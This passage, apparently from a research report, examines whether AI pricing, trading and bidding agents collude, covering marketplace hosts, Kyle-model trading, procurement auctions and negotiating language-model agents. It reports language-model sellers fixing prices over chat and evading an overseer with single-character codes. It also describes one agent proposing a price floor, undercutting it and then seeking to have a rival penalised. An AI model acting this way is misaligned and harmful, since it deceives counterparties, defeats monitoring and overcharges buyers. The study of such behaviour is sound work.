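Fixed thresholds can punish firms for succeeding. Under these rules, a fined firm could not get relief while its market's concentration index, the sum of the squared market shares, was above 0.65. A split of 78 to 22 already exceeds that limit, so a fined firm that won 78 per cent of sales by making a better product could not get relief. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to satisfy the thresholds without competing, and that markets with only two firms are a narrow test. They repeated the experiment in three batches, but the result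 still needs independent replication.

### What works on cartels and might work on agents

A host could borrow some of the methods people have long used to fight cartels. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) considers sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring and audits, market design, and governance.

Audits seem the easiest measure to transfer to markets of AI agents. A host can log every price and message, replay an episode under different conditions, and choose agents to audit at random so that they can't predict an audit and behave well only then. If the host also runs the agents, it could apply Tran and Yu's test by forcing a price cut in a copy of the market. But agents built on the same model may act alike without coordinating, so a suspicious pattern is only a reason to investigate further.

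Sanctions can also be applied to AI agents, since a host can lower an agent's score, take away its tools or exclude it. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learners paid a penalty for charging more than the market average. With a large enough penalty, collusion almost disappeared. Sellers who all charge the same high price would pay nothing under this rule, so it probably works by penalising the first seller to raise its price. It would also penalise a seller that raised its price because its costs had gone up.

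Deciding whom to sanction is harder. Investigators can trace a human cartel to the people who made the decisions, but nobody can easily tell which part of a model's training led to a high price, or which of several agents caused it. A host can avoid the question about training by holding owners responsible for what their agents do. It must still determine which agents caused the high price, and Hartline and colleagues' regret test offers one way to divide the blame.

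Leniency for companies that report their own cartels is the antitrust tool that transfers least well to AI agents. When truck makers fixed prices in Europe, MAN reported the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. A Q-learner has no secret agreement to report, and an agent that can write reports might file false ones against its competitors.

Under one proposal, which Idowu and colleagues attribute to Banerjee, the host promises extra revenue to the first seller that cuts its price, but pays only if rivals then cut theirs. No seller has to confess. Undercutting cost the original Q-learners only a few per cent of their profit, so a fairly small payment would have made it worthwhile. If sellers believe the promise, prices should fall without the host paying anything. But honest sellers follow price cuts too, so the host might pay for ordinary competition. Agents could also take turns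 colluding and claiming the reward.

Hosts can also limit what agents learn about each other. The European Commission took this approach in container shipping when it made companies stop announcing future price increases that they were not bound to carry out. Auction hosts have the further option of collecting sealed bids.

### Agents that come back under a new name

Sanctions are much less effective if an owner can replace a punished agent with a copy. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer who changes 1 per cent of a banned model's parameters and releases it as "Model A.1". It is unclear when a modified agent should count as a new one.

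In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents lasting identities. As Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe the proposal, each agent would have a cryptographic identity that others cannot forge and a record of its activity that nobody can alter. Smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed terms automatically, would check that agents keep within the limits of their tasks.

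An unforgeable identity stops one agent from posing as another, but it doesn't stop an owner from registering a second agent. To prevent that, the host would have to tie each identity to a verified owner or charge for new ones. In the *Institutional AI* market, the first penalty took effect after about five rounds on average. A firm that divided the market as described would earn an extra 1,780 over five rounds, so a refundable deposit would have to exceed 1,780 to discourage firms from colluding, leaving and coming back.

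Activity records would help auditors, but if competitors could also see every sale, they could more easily punish secret price cuts. A host could avoid this by giving full records to auditors and only delayed summaries to sellers.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose partly separate markets for AI agents, called "sandbox economies". Agents might trade there in their own currency, with limits on how much their trading could affect the ordinary economy. This would help contain a crash, and designers could build in incentives that steer agents towards shared goals. Some connection to the outside has to remain, because the market would be useless without it. Separation alone would not lower prices either, since sellers' agents could still collude inside the sandbox, and the people whose agents buy there would pay more.

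### When the host profits from high prices

All of this assumes that the host wants sellers to compete. Whether it does may depend on how it makes money. The table compares three kinds of fee in the worked example. It sets the host's income at 100 when both sellers charge the competitive price, and assumes that the fee is too small to affect prices.

| Host's fee | Both charge 1.473 | Both charge 1.73 | Both charge 1.925 |
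|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount per sale | 100 | 91 | 77 |
| Share of revenue | 100 | 106 | 101 |
| Share of sellers' profit | 100 | 140 | 151 |

A host that charges a fixed amount per sale earns less when prices rise, because buyers buy less. A host that takes a share of revenue, as many marketplaces do, earns most when sellers charge about 1.73, well above the competitive price. A host that takes a share of profit earns most when sellers charge the full monopoly price.

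A host can help sellers collude without intending to. *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces* (Courthoud, 2021) studies a platform whose own learning program chooses which products to promote so as to maximise the platform's profit. It finds that when the platform charges a fee on sellers' profits, the program punishes undercutting and makes collusion easier. In effect, the sellers' programs don't have to learn to punish undercutting themselves.

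A host can still profit from low prices if they attract enough new customers. Johnson and colleagues calculated how many it would need under the dynamic rule, with two sellers and 70 per cent of buyers. In the worked example's market, a host that takes a share of revenue breaks even if each 1 per cent gain in buyers' benefit brings in 2 per cent more customers. A host that charges a fixed fee per sale needs only 0.27 per cent more. If the products are close substitutes, even a host that takes a share of revenue needs 0.29 per cent more. A large marketplace has another reason to favour low prices, since a shopper who comes for a cheap kettle may buy other things.

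Competition from other marketplaces might also discipline a host, unless its contracts weaken that competition. Some hosts use price-parity clauses, which forbid sellers from charging less elsewhere. *The Impact of Platform Most-Favored Nation Clauses on Seller Competition*, a summary of a theoretical study, explains that a host with such a clause can earn more when its sellers collude than when they compete.

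Banning these clauses may not be enough. *Ranking algorithms, learning, and pricing* (Bar-Isaac and Shelegia, 2025) shows that a ranking based on past sales can have the same effect as a parity clause. A seller that offers a lower price on its own website sells less through the marketplace, so it drops in the ranking. The paper also finds that a ranking that ignores prices elsewhere can promote the wrong sellers, so a regulator cannot simply tell hosts to ignore those prices.

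### Who supervises the host?

A host's rules can raise prices directly, as with the cap on discounts in the Eturas case. Hosts therefore seem to need some outside check, and a regulator could watch a few large marketplaces more easily than thousands of sellers' agents.

New digital-market laws in the EU and Britain already restrict what ranking algorithms may do, and some people want regulators to audit them, as Bar-Isaac and Shelegia note. Johnson and colleagues cite scholars who would impose a legal duty on dominant platforms to promote competition, but they do not propose such a duty for hosts themselves. It would be hard to enforce without evidence of what prices would have been under a different ranking. A host could produce that evidence by trying two rankings on comparable groups of products, but it might not want to publish the results.

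Idowu and colleagues recommend that the people who tune agents for performance should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion, and that outside auditors should review the records. By the same reasoning, a marketplace's sales staff should not set those thresholds either, because their targets may depend on commission.

Publishing the rules in advance would also help. In the *Institutional AI* experiment, each run recorded a digital fingerprint of its rule file, so an auditor could check that every penalty followed the published version. This would expose a host that favoured some sellers, but not one whose published thresholds were too lax. Someone would also have to decide who receives the fines, because a host that kept them would profit both from its sellers' high prices and from punishing the sellers for charging them.

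## Do the lessons hold for agents that trade in financial markets?

A stock exchange is also a marketplace whose host sees every order, and programs already do much of the trading there. But collusion works differently in a financial market, because a trader has no price of its own to keep high. An informed trader profits from knowing, for example, that a share is worth more than its price. Each share it buys pushes the price up and reveals part of what it knows. If several traders know the same thing, their combined profit is highest when each buys less than it would if they were competing.

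### The Kyle market

Economists often study this with Albert Kyle's 1985 model. In the version that Tran and Yu use, two informed traders learn privately how far an asset's value differs from what everyone else expects. Noise traders buy and sell at random, perhaps because they need cash. A market maker, the dealer who takes the other side of every trade, sees only the sum of all orders, so it can't tell which are informed. It moves the price by λ for each unit of net buying.

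A trader's intensity is the size of its order for each unit of difference between the asset's actual and expected value. In the table, the asset is worth 1 more than expected, λ is 0.471, and the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 1.

| Situation | Own order | Rival's order | Average price rise | Own average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.236 |
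| Both hold back as a cartel | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.265 |
| Trading harder than a rival that holds back | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.298 |
| Holding back while the rival trades harder | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.199 |

The cartel earns 9/8 of the competitive profit, and the price reflects half of the news instead of two-thirds. Either trader can gain by cheating, just as a seller can by undercutting. By the formula used for the two sellers, the threat of a return to competition prevents this if δ is at least 0.53 and each trader can tell when the other has cheated.

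The 9/8 ratio assumes that the market maker never adjusts λ. If it learns that informed traders now place smaller orders on the same news, it will move the price more for each unit ordered. λ then settles at 0.50, and the cartel's advantage shrinks from 12.5 to 6 per cent. The noise traders pay for that advantage, because their orders now move the price against them by 6 per cent more.

### Why Q-learning traders hold back

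Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the informed traders with Q-learners. They added a group of investors who ignore news, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. Their market maker also tries to avoid holding a large stock of the asset. When many investors ignore news, the price depends mainly on the balance of orders.

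Each period, two programs trade a new short-lived asset, much like an option about to expire. Each program is given the asset's exact value and the previous period's value and price, but not the other program's orders. It then chooses among 15 order sizes. The researchers ran 1,000 markets for each setting and stopped each one once the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million periods.

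With little noise trading, the profit index was about 0.75. That is close to the 0.85 in the pricing experiment, but profits were only about 10 per cent above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel would gain little in this market.

The programs used the price to detect and punish aggressive trading by each other. When the researchers forced one to trade more aggressively for a single period, it profited at first, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The researchers also added random outside orders. An order worth 0.25 per cent of a program's usual order had no effect, but orders worth 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all set off similar aggressive trading, which was mostly over within two periods. The programs therefore sometimes punished each other for trades neither had made. When the programs could no longer see the last price, the index fell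 to zero.

When there is a lot of noise trading, a trading program can infer little from the price about what its rival did. When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively, it made money and the other didn't react. Left alone, both programs still traded less aggressively, because of a bias in how they learned.

The Kyle market above shows how this can happen. Suppose one trader orders 0.53 and the other tries 0.80. On average, the larger order earns about 0.30, more than the 0.265 from ordering 0.53. But if the noise traders buy 1.5 units, the price overshoots and the larger order loses 0.27. If they sell 1.5 units, it earns 0.86. After a loss like this, a Q-learner lowers its estimate for the larger order and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. After a gain, it keeps repeating the order, and its estimate soon comes down to a realistic level. Large orders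 are affected most because their profits vary more with noise.

Dou and colleagues found the same bias at every level of noise when few investors ignored the news. That may be why the trading Q-learners in Tran and Yu's audit held back without punishing anyone, since no investors in their market ignore the news. A Q-learner that cared only about the current period held back even more, which fear of punishment cannot explain. With much less noise, the rival responded somewhat, but trading harder was still profitable.

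### Why the cause matters for the remedy

Measures to curb punishment can make the learning bias worse. Punishment relies on prices that show what rivals did, so a regulator might delay or blur the prices that programs see. But other investors need those prices too, and in the simulations, adding noise first lowered the traders' profits and then raised them again as the learning bias replaced punishment.

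Better learning can correct the bias, which disappeared in Tran and Yu's market when the programs calculated after each period what other orders would have earned. Competition might also correct it, since a firm with a better program could trade more aggressively and keep the gain. But where programs use punishment, giving them more information may increase the harm. When Dou and colleagues let their programs remember more past prices and orders, punishment became more effective and profits rose.

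An outcome-based rule would have an advantage here because, when the asset expires, the regulator learns what it was worth and can calculate what a larger order would have earned without estimating anyone's costs. But the regulator would also need to know how sure the trader was when placing the order, because a small order may just reflect doubt.

### How much the simulations prove

Aaron Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues say there was none. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, but Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. They concede that the learning bias might not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition.

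Other investors lose money whatever the programs' behavior is called. In the low-noise market, each program earned about 54 per period, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. Most of that loss comes from trading against someone better informed. By the model's formulas, these investors would have lost about 98 to two competing traders, so they lost roughly 10 more because the programs held back.

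The objection that learning takes too long is even stronger here than in pricing. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which would take between eight months and 1,600 years at one period a second, day and night. Firms can train programs in simulation instead, but punishment learned there may again fail with new partners. The learning bias is more worrying in this respect, because a program could bring it to the live market without needing a particular partner.

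Evidence from real markets is missing. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, notes that the data for such studies are not readily available. He also describes newer simulations in which programs that plan ahead buy aggressively together, creating a bubble, and then sell together, crashing the price. He told the forum that this matters more for financial stability, according to The Star's *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026).

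### Language models as traders

Tran and Yu also put language models in the Kyle market and told them to maximise total profit, without mentioning competition or collusion. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with reasoning turned on, traded at almost exactly the competitive intensity whether there was little noise trading or a lot. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, traded far too intensely when there was little noise trading, and less intensely than a cartel would when there was a lot.

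A fixed trading rule can produce this pattern. After reinforcement learning against copies of itself, the even smaller Qwen3-0.6B placed an order equal to the asset value it was shown, which is an intensity of 1. When the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 2, the competitive intensity is 1.41 and the cartel's is 1.06, so the model's trading resembled a cartel member's and earned 1.15 times the competitive profit. But its rival never reacted to a deviation, and the model traded the same way when it had no rival. With half as much noise, the same rule would be more aggressive than competitive trading.

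Language-model traders can still restrain competition in other settings. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) put five buyers and five sellers, all language models, in a market where both sides name prices. Sellers colluded more when they could talk, and mixing models did not always reduce collusion.

Agents may also move together without colluding. Markets can produce accurate prices even when individual traders are naive, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this depends on the mistakes being independent, and that agents built on the same model may share mistakes. The evidence so far is mixed. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money. Q-learners coordinated closely but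 were prone to runs. Language models were less prone to runs, and their behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

### Design rules that already apply to trading programs

In trading, the law already constrains how autonomous programs are designed. The main EU rules are Article 17 of MiFID II, a directive on financial markets, and a technical standard called RTS 6. They apply when a program determines any aspect of an order beyond where to send it, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). They would therefore cover a language-model agent that chooses what to buy or at what price.

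Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* explains that firms must test their trading programs to ensure that the programs do not contribute to disorderly markets or market abuse. Their systems must cope with twice the highest trading volume of the past six months, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* lists the checks that each order must pass, including size caps and "price collars", which catch orders too far from the market price. Firms also need a "kill" function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once, and exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply.

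In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule of 2010 puts the main duty on brokers. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no checks. A broker must now block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The rule leaves more of the detail to brokers than RTS 6 leaves to firms. Separate exchange rules provide for trading halts. Bloomberg Law's *The Messy, Booming, Unproven World of AI-Powered Day Trading* (2026) reports that individuals have begun running their own trading agents, and a broker's checks cover their orders too.

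These rules mainly target accidents and sudden crashes. Traders who quietly hold back would pass every check.

| Requirement | What it is meant to stop | Why traders who hold back would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Programs that malfunction or disrupt trading | A firm tests its own program, without its competitors' |
| Limits on orders | Mistaken or runaway orders | Their orders are smaller than competitive ones |
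| Kill function | A program out of control | Nothing appears to be wrong |
| Trading halts | Sudden crashes | Prices move too little in response to news |

Bans on market manipulation don't fill the gap either, because placing a small order doesn't mislead anyone. American antitrust law applies to financial markets, but it still requires an agreement. The planning programs that Goldstein describes might trigger a trading halt, but only after the crash had begun.

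The rules have a mixed record even against accidents. In August 2012, when the market access rule was already in force, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to CMS, a 2022 review in Europe found that firms' checks varied widely and were not always robust. Trading halts can also backfire. In January 2016, China suspended a new rule for market-wide halts after four trading days because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before a halt began. Still, Tobias Adrian's *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026) credits halts and kill switches with helping to contain stress in highly liquid markets, though he expects them to work less well in private or fragmented ones.

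### What financial regulators say

Adrian, of the International Monetary Fund, also warned that trading between autonomous agents may promote collusion and that regulators may struggle to detect it. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech given the same day, Sarah Breeden (2026) was more concerned that agents might respond alike to the same trigger and make a crisis worse. She said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She also raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch.

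The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), addressed AI in a February briefing for national supervisors. But Linklaters points out that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically mentions AI. A briefing also cannot add a rule against tacit collusion.

The most relevant work may be on testing agents together. *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a simulated market that the BIS is building with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Central banks will use it to watch language-model agents manage portfolios and study what leads them to make the same decisions. A similar simulation could also test for collusion if supervisors made one agent trade more aggressively and watched how the others responded. A single firm could not run that test properly because it has no access to its competitors' programs, but a regulator or an exchange could require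 firms to submit them.

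## Do the lessons hold for agents that bid for contracts?

Firms may also use agents to bid for contracts. In procurement, a buyer such as a city invites bids for work it needs, and the lowest acceptable bid wins. Firms can get a higher price without all charging it if they choose one firm to win and make sure it faces no serious rival. This is called bid-rigging.

### How bidders take turns

Suppose a city has one road resurfaced every month. Any of three firms could do the job for $100,000, and everyone knows the city will pay at most $130,000. If the firms compete, the winning bid will be close to $100,000. If they take turns, the bids might look like this:

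| Contract | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $129,000 | $134,000 | No bid | A |
| 2 | $136,000 | $129,000 | $133,000 | B |
| 3 | No bid | $135,000 | $129,000 | C |

Over three contracts, the city overpays by about $87,000. The losers either stay out or submit "cover bids", which are meant to lose but make the tender look contested. Each firm is rewarded for losing with a turn to win, so the firms don't have to pay each other.

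A firm could cheat by bidding $128,000 out of turn and earning $28,000. Suppose the others then compete on every later contract, so that nobody makes a profit again. The firm that has just won has the most reason to cheat, because its next turn is furthest away. If δ is the weight it puts on profit from the next contract relative to this one, waiting is worth

29,000 × (δ² + δ⁵ + δ⁸ + …) = 29,000 × δ²/(1 − δ³)

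This is at least 28,000 if δ is at least about 0.75. The threshold for the two sellers in the earlier pricing example was 0.39. Firms need more patience to keep a rotation going because each earns nothing while it waits.

### What differs from posted prices

Contracts come up less often than shop sales, and each one is worth more. Suppose a firm values next year's profit at 91 per cent of this year's. With monthly contracts, its δ is 0.99 and rotation is easy to sustain. If the city awarded one large contract every five years, δ would be 0.62 and the firm would cheat. Larger, rarer contracts therefore make rotation harder, though small firms may be unable to bid for them.

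Firms also submit sealed bids, so nobody can see a rival's price and undercut it before the deadline. But Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, point out that bidders can still collude against the buyer by taking turns winning, even if they learn only who won each time. If a firm wins out of turn, the others know that it cheated.

The buyer's main advantage is that it writes the rules. It decides who may bid, how it sets the price and what it reveals afterwards. Unlike a marketplace host that takes a share of revenue, it also has a direct interest in a low price.

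### Learning programs in two kinds of auction

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested how the pricing rule affects Q-learners. Their auctions sold an item to the highest bidder, as online advertising auctions do, but the same logic applies when the lowest bidder wins a contract. The figures below are their results converted to the city's road contract, with two firms that can bid from $101,500 to $128,500 in steps of $1,500.

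The lowest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions, but it is paid its own bid in the first and the second-lowest bid in the second. In a second-price auction, a firm's bid therefore affects only whether it wins, so it does best to bid as close to its cost as it can. If the firms met only once, both would bid $101,500 under either rule.

The programs had no memory of earlier auctions and learned only from their own results. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. Under the second-price rule, the programs always ended at $101,500. Under the first-price rule, prices averaged about $122,800 and varied widely between runs.

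Suppose both programs bid $121,000 in a first-price auction, and one discovers that $119,500 wins every contract. The other keeps losing and tries different bids until it also settles on $119,500. Each now wins half the time, as before, but for less money. Like the sellers that misjudged a price cut, they still overestimate what the old price would earn them, so their bids tend to drift back up. In a second-price auction, the program that undercuts is paid the amount its rival bid, however low its own bid. It has no reason to stay just one step below, so its rival may have to bid much lower to win.

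Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested other explanations. Programs that could try only neighbouring bids behaved much the same, so the difficulty of finding profitable bids does not fully explain the high prices. When the researchers started the programs at high prices, those in the second-price auction bid prices down but those in the first-price auction did not. The two formats therefore differed not only because programs in second-price auctions never discovered high prices.

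A third program made high prices harder to sustain, but high prices returned when the programs put more weight on the future. An outsider that bid at random did more to help the buyer. In the road example, the two programs' best joint response to such an outsider would be to bid $115,000, but they mostly bid $110,500 or $112,000. Lowering the buyer's maximum price helped less. It ruled out the highest bids but made it easier for the programs to coordinate on the best price still allowed, because they could stay out by bidding above the maximum, and real firms can always stay out too.

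These results may not apply to other bidding software. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) argues that the contrast between the two rules comes entirely from Q-learning, whereas the main advertising platforms mostly use software that spreads a fixed budget across many auctions. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) likewise links low first-price revenue to particular Q-learning programs with identical setups. The objection about learning time is also stronger in procurement, because a million auctions would take about 83,000 years at one contract a month.

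### Should the buyer reveal the winning bid?

Banchio and Skrzypacz found that first-price auctions became competitive when each program was told after each auction what bid would have won. In the road example, the price fell to about $103,000. A program can use this information to calculate what its other possible bids would have earned. Once both programs had moved from $121,000 to $119,500, each could calculate that its old bid would now lose to its rival's and earn nothing, so the programs no longer drifted back to it. Google began giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it moved its Ad Manager auctions from second-price to first-price.

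This conflicts with the usual warning to public buyers that publishing bids helps a cartel check that its members are bidding as agreed. Both can be right because they concern different bidders. The programs in the experiment could not remember past auctions, so they could not take turns winning or punish anyone. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that if firms switched to programs that remember recent bids, revealing bids might encourage rotation. A cautious buyer could privately tell each bidder what price would have won, without revealing who else bid or how much. This would not stop rotation if the buyer has to announce the winner.

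The choice of pricing rule involves a similar trade-off. A second-price auction protects the buyer from simple learning programs but leaves the buyer more exposed to bidders that can coordinate. Two firms that take turns in a second-price auction can have the chosen winner bid $101,500 and the other bid $128,500, which is the price the winner receives. The other firm could take the contract only by matching or beating $101,500, which would earn it almost nothing, so it needs very little patience to wait its turn. In a first-price auction, by contrast, Banchio and Skrzypacz calculate that two firms taking turns need a δ of about 0.62.

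Language models may not follow the logic of the second-price rule either. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, bid 82 to 88 per cent of an item's value under both rules, although bidding below value is a mistake in a second-price auction. When the auction instead raised the price step by step until bidders dropped out, GPT-4o and three other families of older models all adopted the correct strategy of leaving once the price passed their value. Newer models tended to work out a bid formally or bid their true value. A buyer could run a similar auction by lowering the price step by step, but firms that can see who is still bidding would also find it easier to police a cartel.

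### Language models that sell in auctions

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, the experiment with five buyers and five sellers mentioned earlier, also tested the effects of oversight and pressure. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues gave each seller a cost of 80, told each buyer that the good was worth 100, and treated 90 as the competitive price. Each agent could trade one unit per round for 30 rounds. The price of each trade was the midpoint between the matched bid and offer. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

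In some sessions, the sellers could send each other messages. Sometimes an overseer also read the messages and limited the sellers to five characters per message if it found clear collusion. In other sessions, the chief executive told sellers in a message that management was tracking their average sale price and would "decommission" any that failed to keep healthy margins. The last column is an estimate based on average prices and profits.

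| GPT-4.1 sellers | Average price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades, of a possible 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.7 (86.2–89.7) | 613 | 79 |
| Messages | 90.5 (88.1–92.9) | 451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | 86.2 (85.2–87.3) | 365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure | 96.3 (95.8–96.6) | 378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | 96.2 (95.7–96.6) | 450 | 28 |

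Sellers that could send messages asked for higher prices and, according to another model that read their reasoning, coordinated more. But the average price they obtained was barely above 90, and its interval overlaps the one for sellers without messages. They also earned less because they made fewer sales.

The overseer lowered prices, although some sellers still tried to coordinate by using single characters such as "~" to mean that prices should stay the same. Pressure from the chief executive almost completely cancelled the overseer's effect. An owner's instructions may therefore influence an agent more than a buyer's ban on collusion. But, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge, a seller told to protect its margins may hold out for a high price without colluding.

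Changing the model had a less certain effect. Prices averaged 91.4 with GPT-4.1 sellers, 88.6 with sellers using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (also from early 2025), and 89.4 with a mixed group, but the intervals overlap. The mixed group earned the most.

The benchmark of 90 is also doubtful. With five identical buyers and five identical sellers, everyone can trade at any price between 80 and 100, and at any such price no seller gains by asking for less. So 90 is just the midpoint of a range of competitive prices, and a price of 96 does not by itself show collusion.

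The agents' messages can be better evidence. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated auction with an optional chat channel. Nobody told the agents to collude, but models from every major developer used the channel to set price floors and form cartels. One agent proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next round and promised that "no undercutting" would secure that price. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they told each agent to maximise profit and that it was purely an execution algorithm. Still, the agents openly proposed to fix prices, which is explicit collusion if the others agree.

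### What newer models do

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) reran Agrawal and colleagues' market in a small pilot with OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna. The pilot allowed messages and included the pressure from the chief executive. Only one of the five sessions had a price above 92, at 97.13. Prices in the other four were between 86.68 and 90.50, far below the 96 that GPT-4.1 sellers obtained under the same pressure. Five sessions are too few to show that newer models collude less.

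All five sellers in each session asked for the same price every hour. Cahyono then removed the pressure in copies of the market and, in some of them, also erased the sellers' memories and messages. The price stayed the same for ten more hours, even when the sellers remembered nothing, because they read the public record of past trades and matched it. They lost nothing by matching it, since no seller could gain by asking for less.

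Struski, Swistak and colleagues' *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) copied the design of a 1962 experiment with people by the economist Vernon Smith. The market had eleven buyers and eleven sellers, and a single competitive price at which six of each would trade. Agents could not send messages, and each knew only its own cost or value and the history of offers. The table shows results from the fifth and last round, averaged over ten runs for each model.

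| Traders | Average price | Trades |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive prediction | 2.00 | 6 |
| People (1962) | 2.03 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.13 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.24 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.82 | 3.5 |

Prices ended 12 per cent above the competitive level in the Gemini market and 9 per cent below it in the GPT-5.4 market. GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers in one-cent steps and ran out of time before agreeing. Struski and colleagues conclude that high prices and small undercuts are weaker evidence of collusion among language models than economists usually assume, because these agents may fail to reach the competitive price for other reasons.

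None of these markets was a sealed tender, in which each firm submits one bid without seeing the other bids. Bidders in a sealed tender have fewer public prices to match, so the messages and the record of past winners would probably matter more.

### Looking for suspicious bids

Competition authorities have long used statistical screens to look for bid-rigging. A screen searches past tenders for patterns that would be unlikely if firms had bid independently, such as winners taking turns or losing bids that are always far too high. If three equally strong firms competed for nine contracts, the chance that they would win in a strictly repeating order is about 1 in 3,300. But honest firms can also seem to take turns, because a firm that has just won a contract may be too busy to bid low for the next. So a screen can justify an investigation, but proof has to come from other evidence, such as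 the firms' messages.

Language-model agents that agreed to take turns would leave the same pattern of wins as people who do so, and probably a log of their messages. Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners would be much harder to catch. They ended up bidding the same as each other whether prices were high or competitive, and a random draw decided the winner, so a search for turn-taking would find nothing. Only the price would look suspicious, and the buyer would have to know the firms' costs to judge whether it was too high.

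High prices can also have several causes at once. In an electricity market, the grid operator buys power from the generators that bid lowest. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) simulated these markets with bidding programs that learn, and found signs of punishment in two cases with low demand. In those cases, bids stayed above the competitive level even when the programs were set to value only present profit, because the layout of the network shielded some generators from competition. In a third case, prices were high with no sign of punishment.

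Another standard screen checks whether two firms' bids rise and fall together after allowing for the features of each contract. Xu and colleagues measured this in simulated auctions with twenty language models, each run with three different sets of instructions. With randomness set fairly low, the remaining correlation was 0.053 between agents on the same model and practically zero between agents on different models. The same-model correlation arose without any agreement between the owners. It is so small that a buyer would need about 2,800 shared auctions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and it disappeared when the models' answers were more random.

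Real bidders' bids can be strongly correlated for lawful reasons. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from 39 bidders in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Some operators lawfully bid under several names, and their bids moved together almost perfectly, so a collusion screen would flag them first. To wrongly flag only 5 per cent of the apparently independent pairs, the screen would need a correlation threshold of at least 0.50. Collecting more data would not lower that threshold, because the correlations are real. These bidders do not use language models, so the figures may differ for agents that do.

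Xu and colleagues suggest counting a market's independent decision-makers instead of trying to separate lawful correlation from conspiracy. In one day of the Ethereum data, 40 names belonged to 23 operators, and grouping the names by operator more than tripled the usual index of market concentration. A city could similarly require each bidder to disclose who controls it and which model and vendor it uses to prepare its bids. If three bids came from three firms using the same vendor's agent, the city would know before awarding the contract that it might have fewer than three independent competitors.

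## Do the lessons hold for agents that negotiate and can talk to each other?

Firms can submit sealed bids without talking to each other, but much other business happens in conversation. Two Q-learners can send each other only prices, so they can reach a high price only by trial and error. A language-model agent can propose a price floor to a rival, which can accept it in a single reply. Such agents are also trained on text about cartels, so they can usually state that these are illegal. They bargain with suppliers and customers too, who can lose out to a better negotiator even when no sellers collude.

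### Vending machines on the same street

Andon Labs is a company that gives AI models businesses to run. In its *Vending-Bench 2* test, a model operates a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500, and tries to make as much money as it can. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email each other and trade goods. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

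In July 2026 the competitors were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They knew they were writing to other AI models but saw only human pseudonyms, Inc. Russia reports. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol suggested a minimum price of $2.15 and, once the others agreed, cut its own to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes.

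To see why Sol might do this, suppose the three machines sell 90 bottles a day between them. If all charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. If Sol charges $2.14 and every customer goes to the cheapest machine, Sol sells all 90 and makes $57.60. In the actual game, Opus's water sales did fall to zero overnight, and the next day it also charged $2.14. Sol then complained to the game's management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus. The management accepted complaints but never acted on any.

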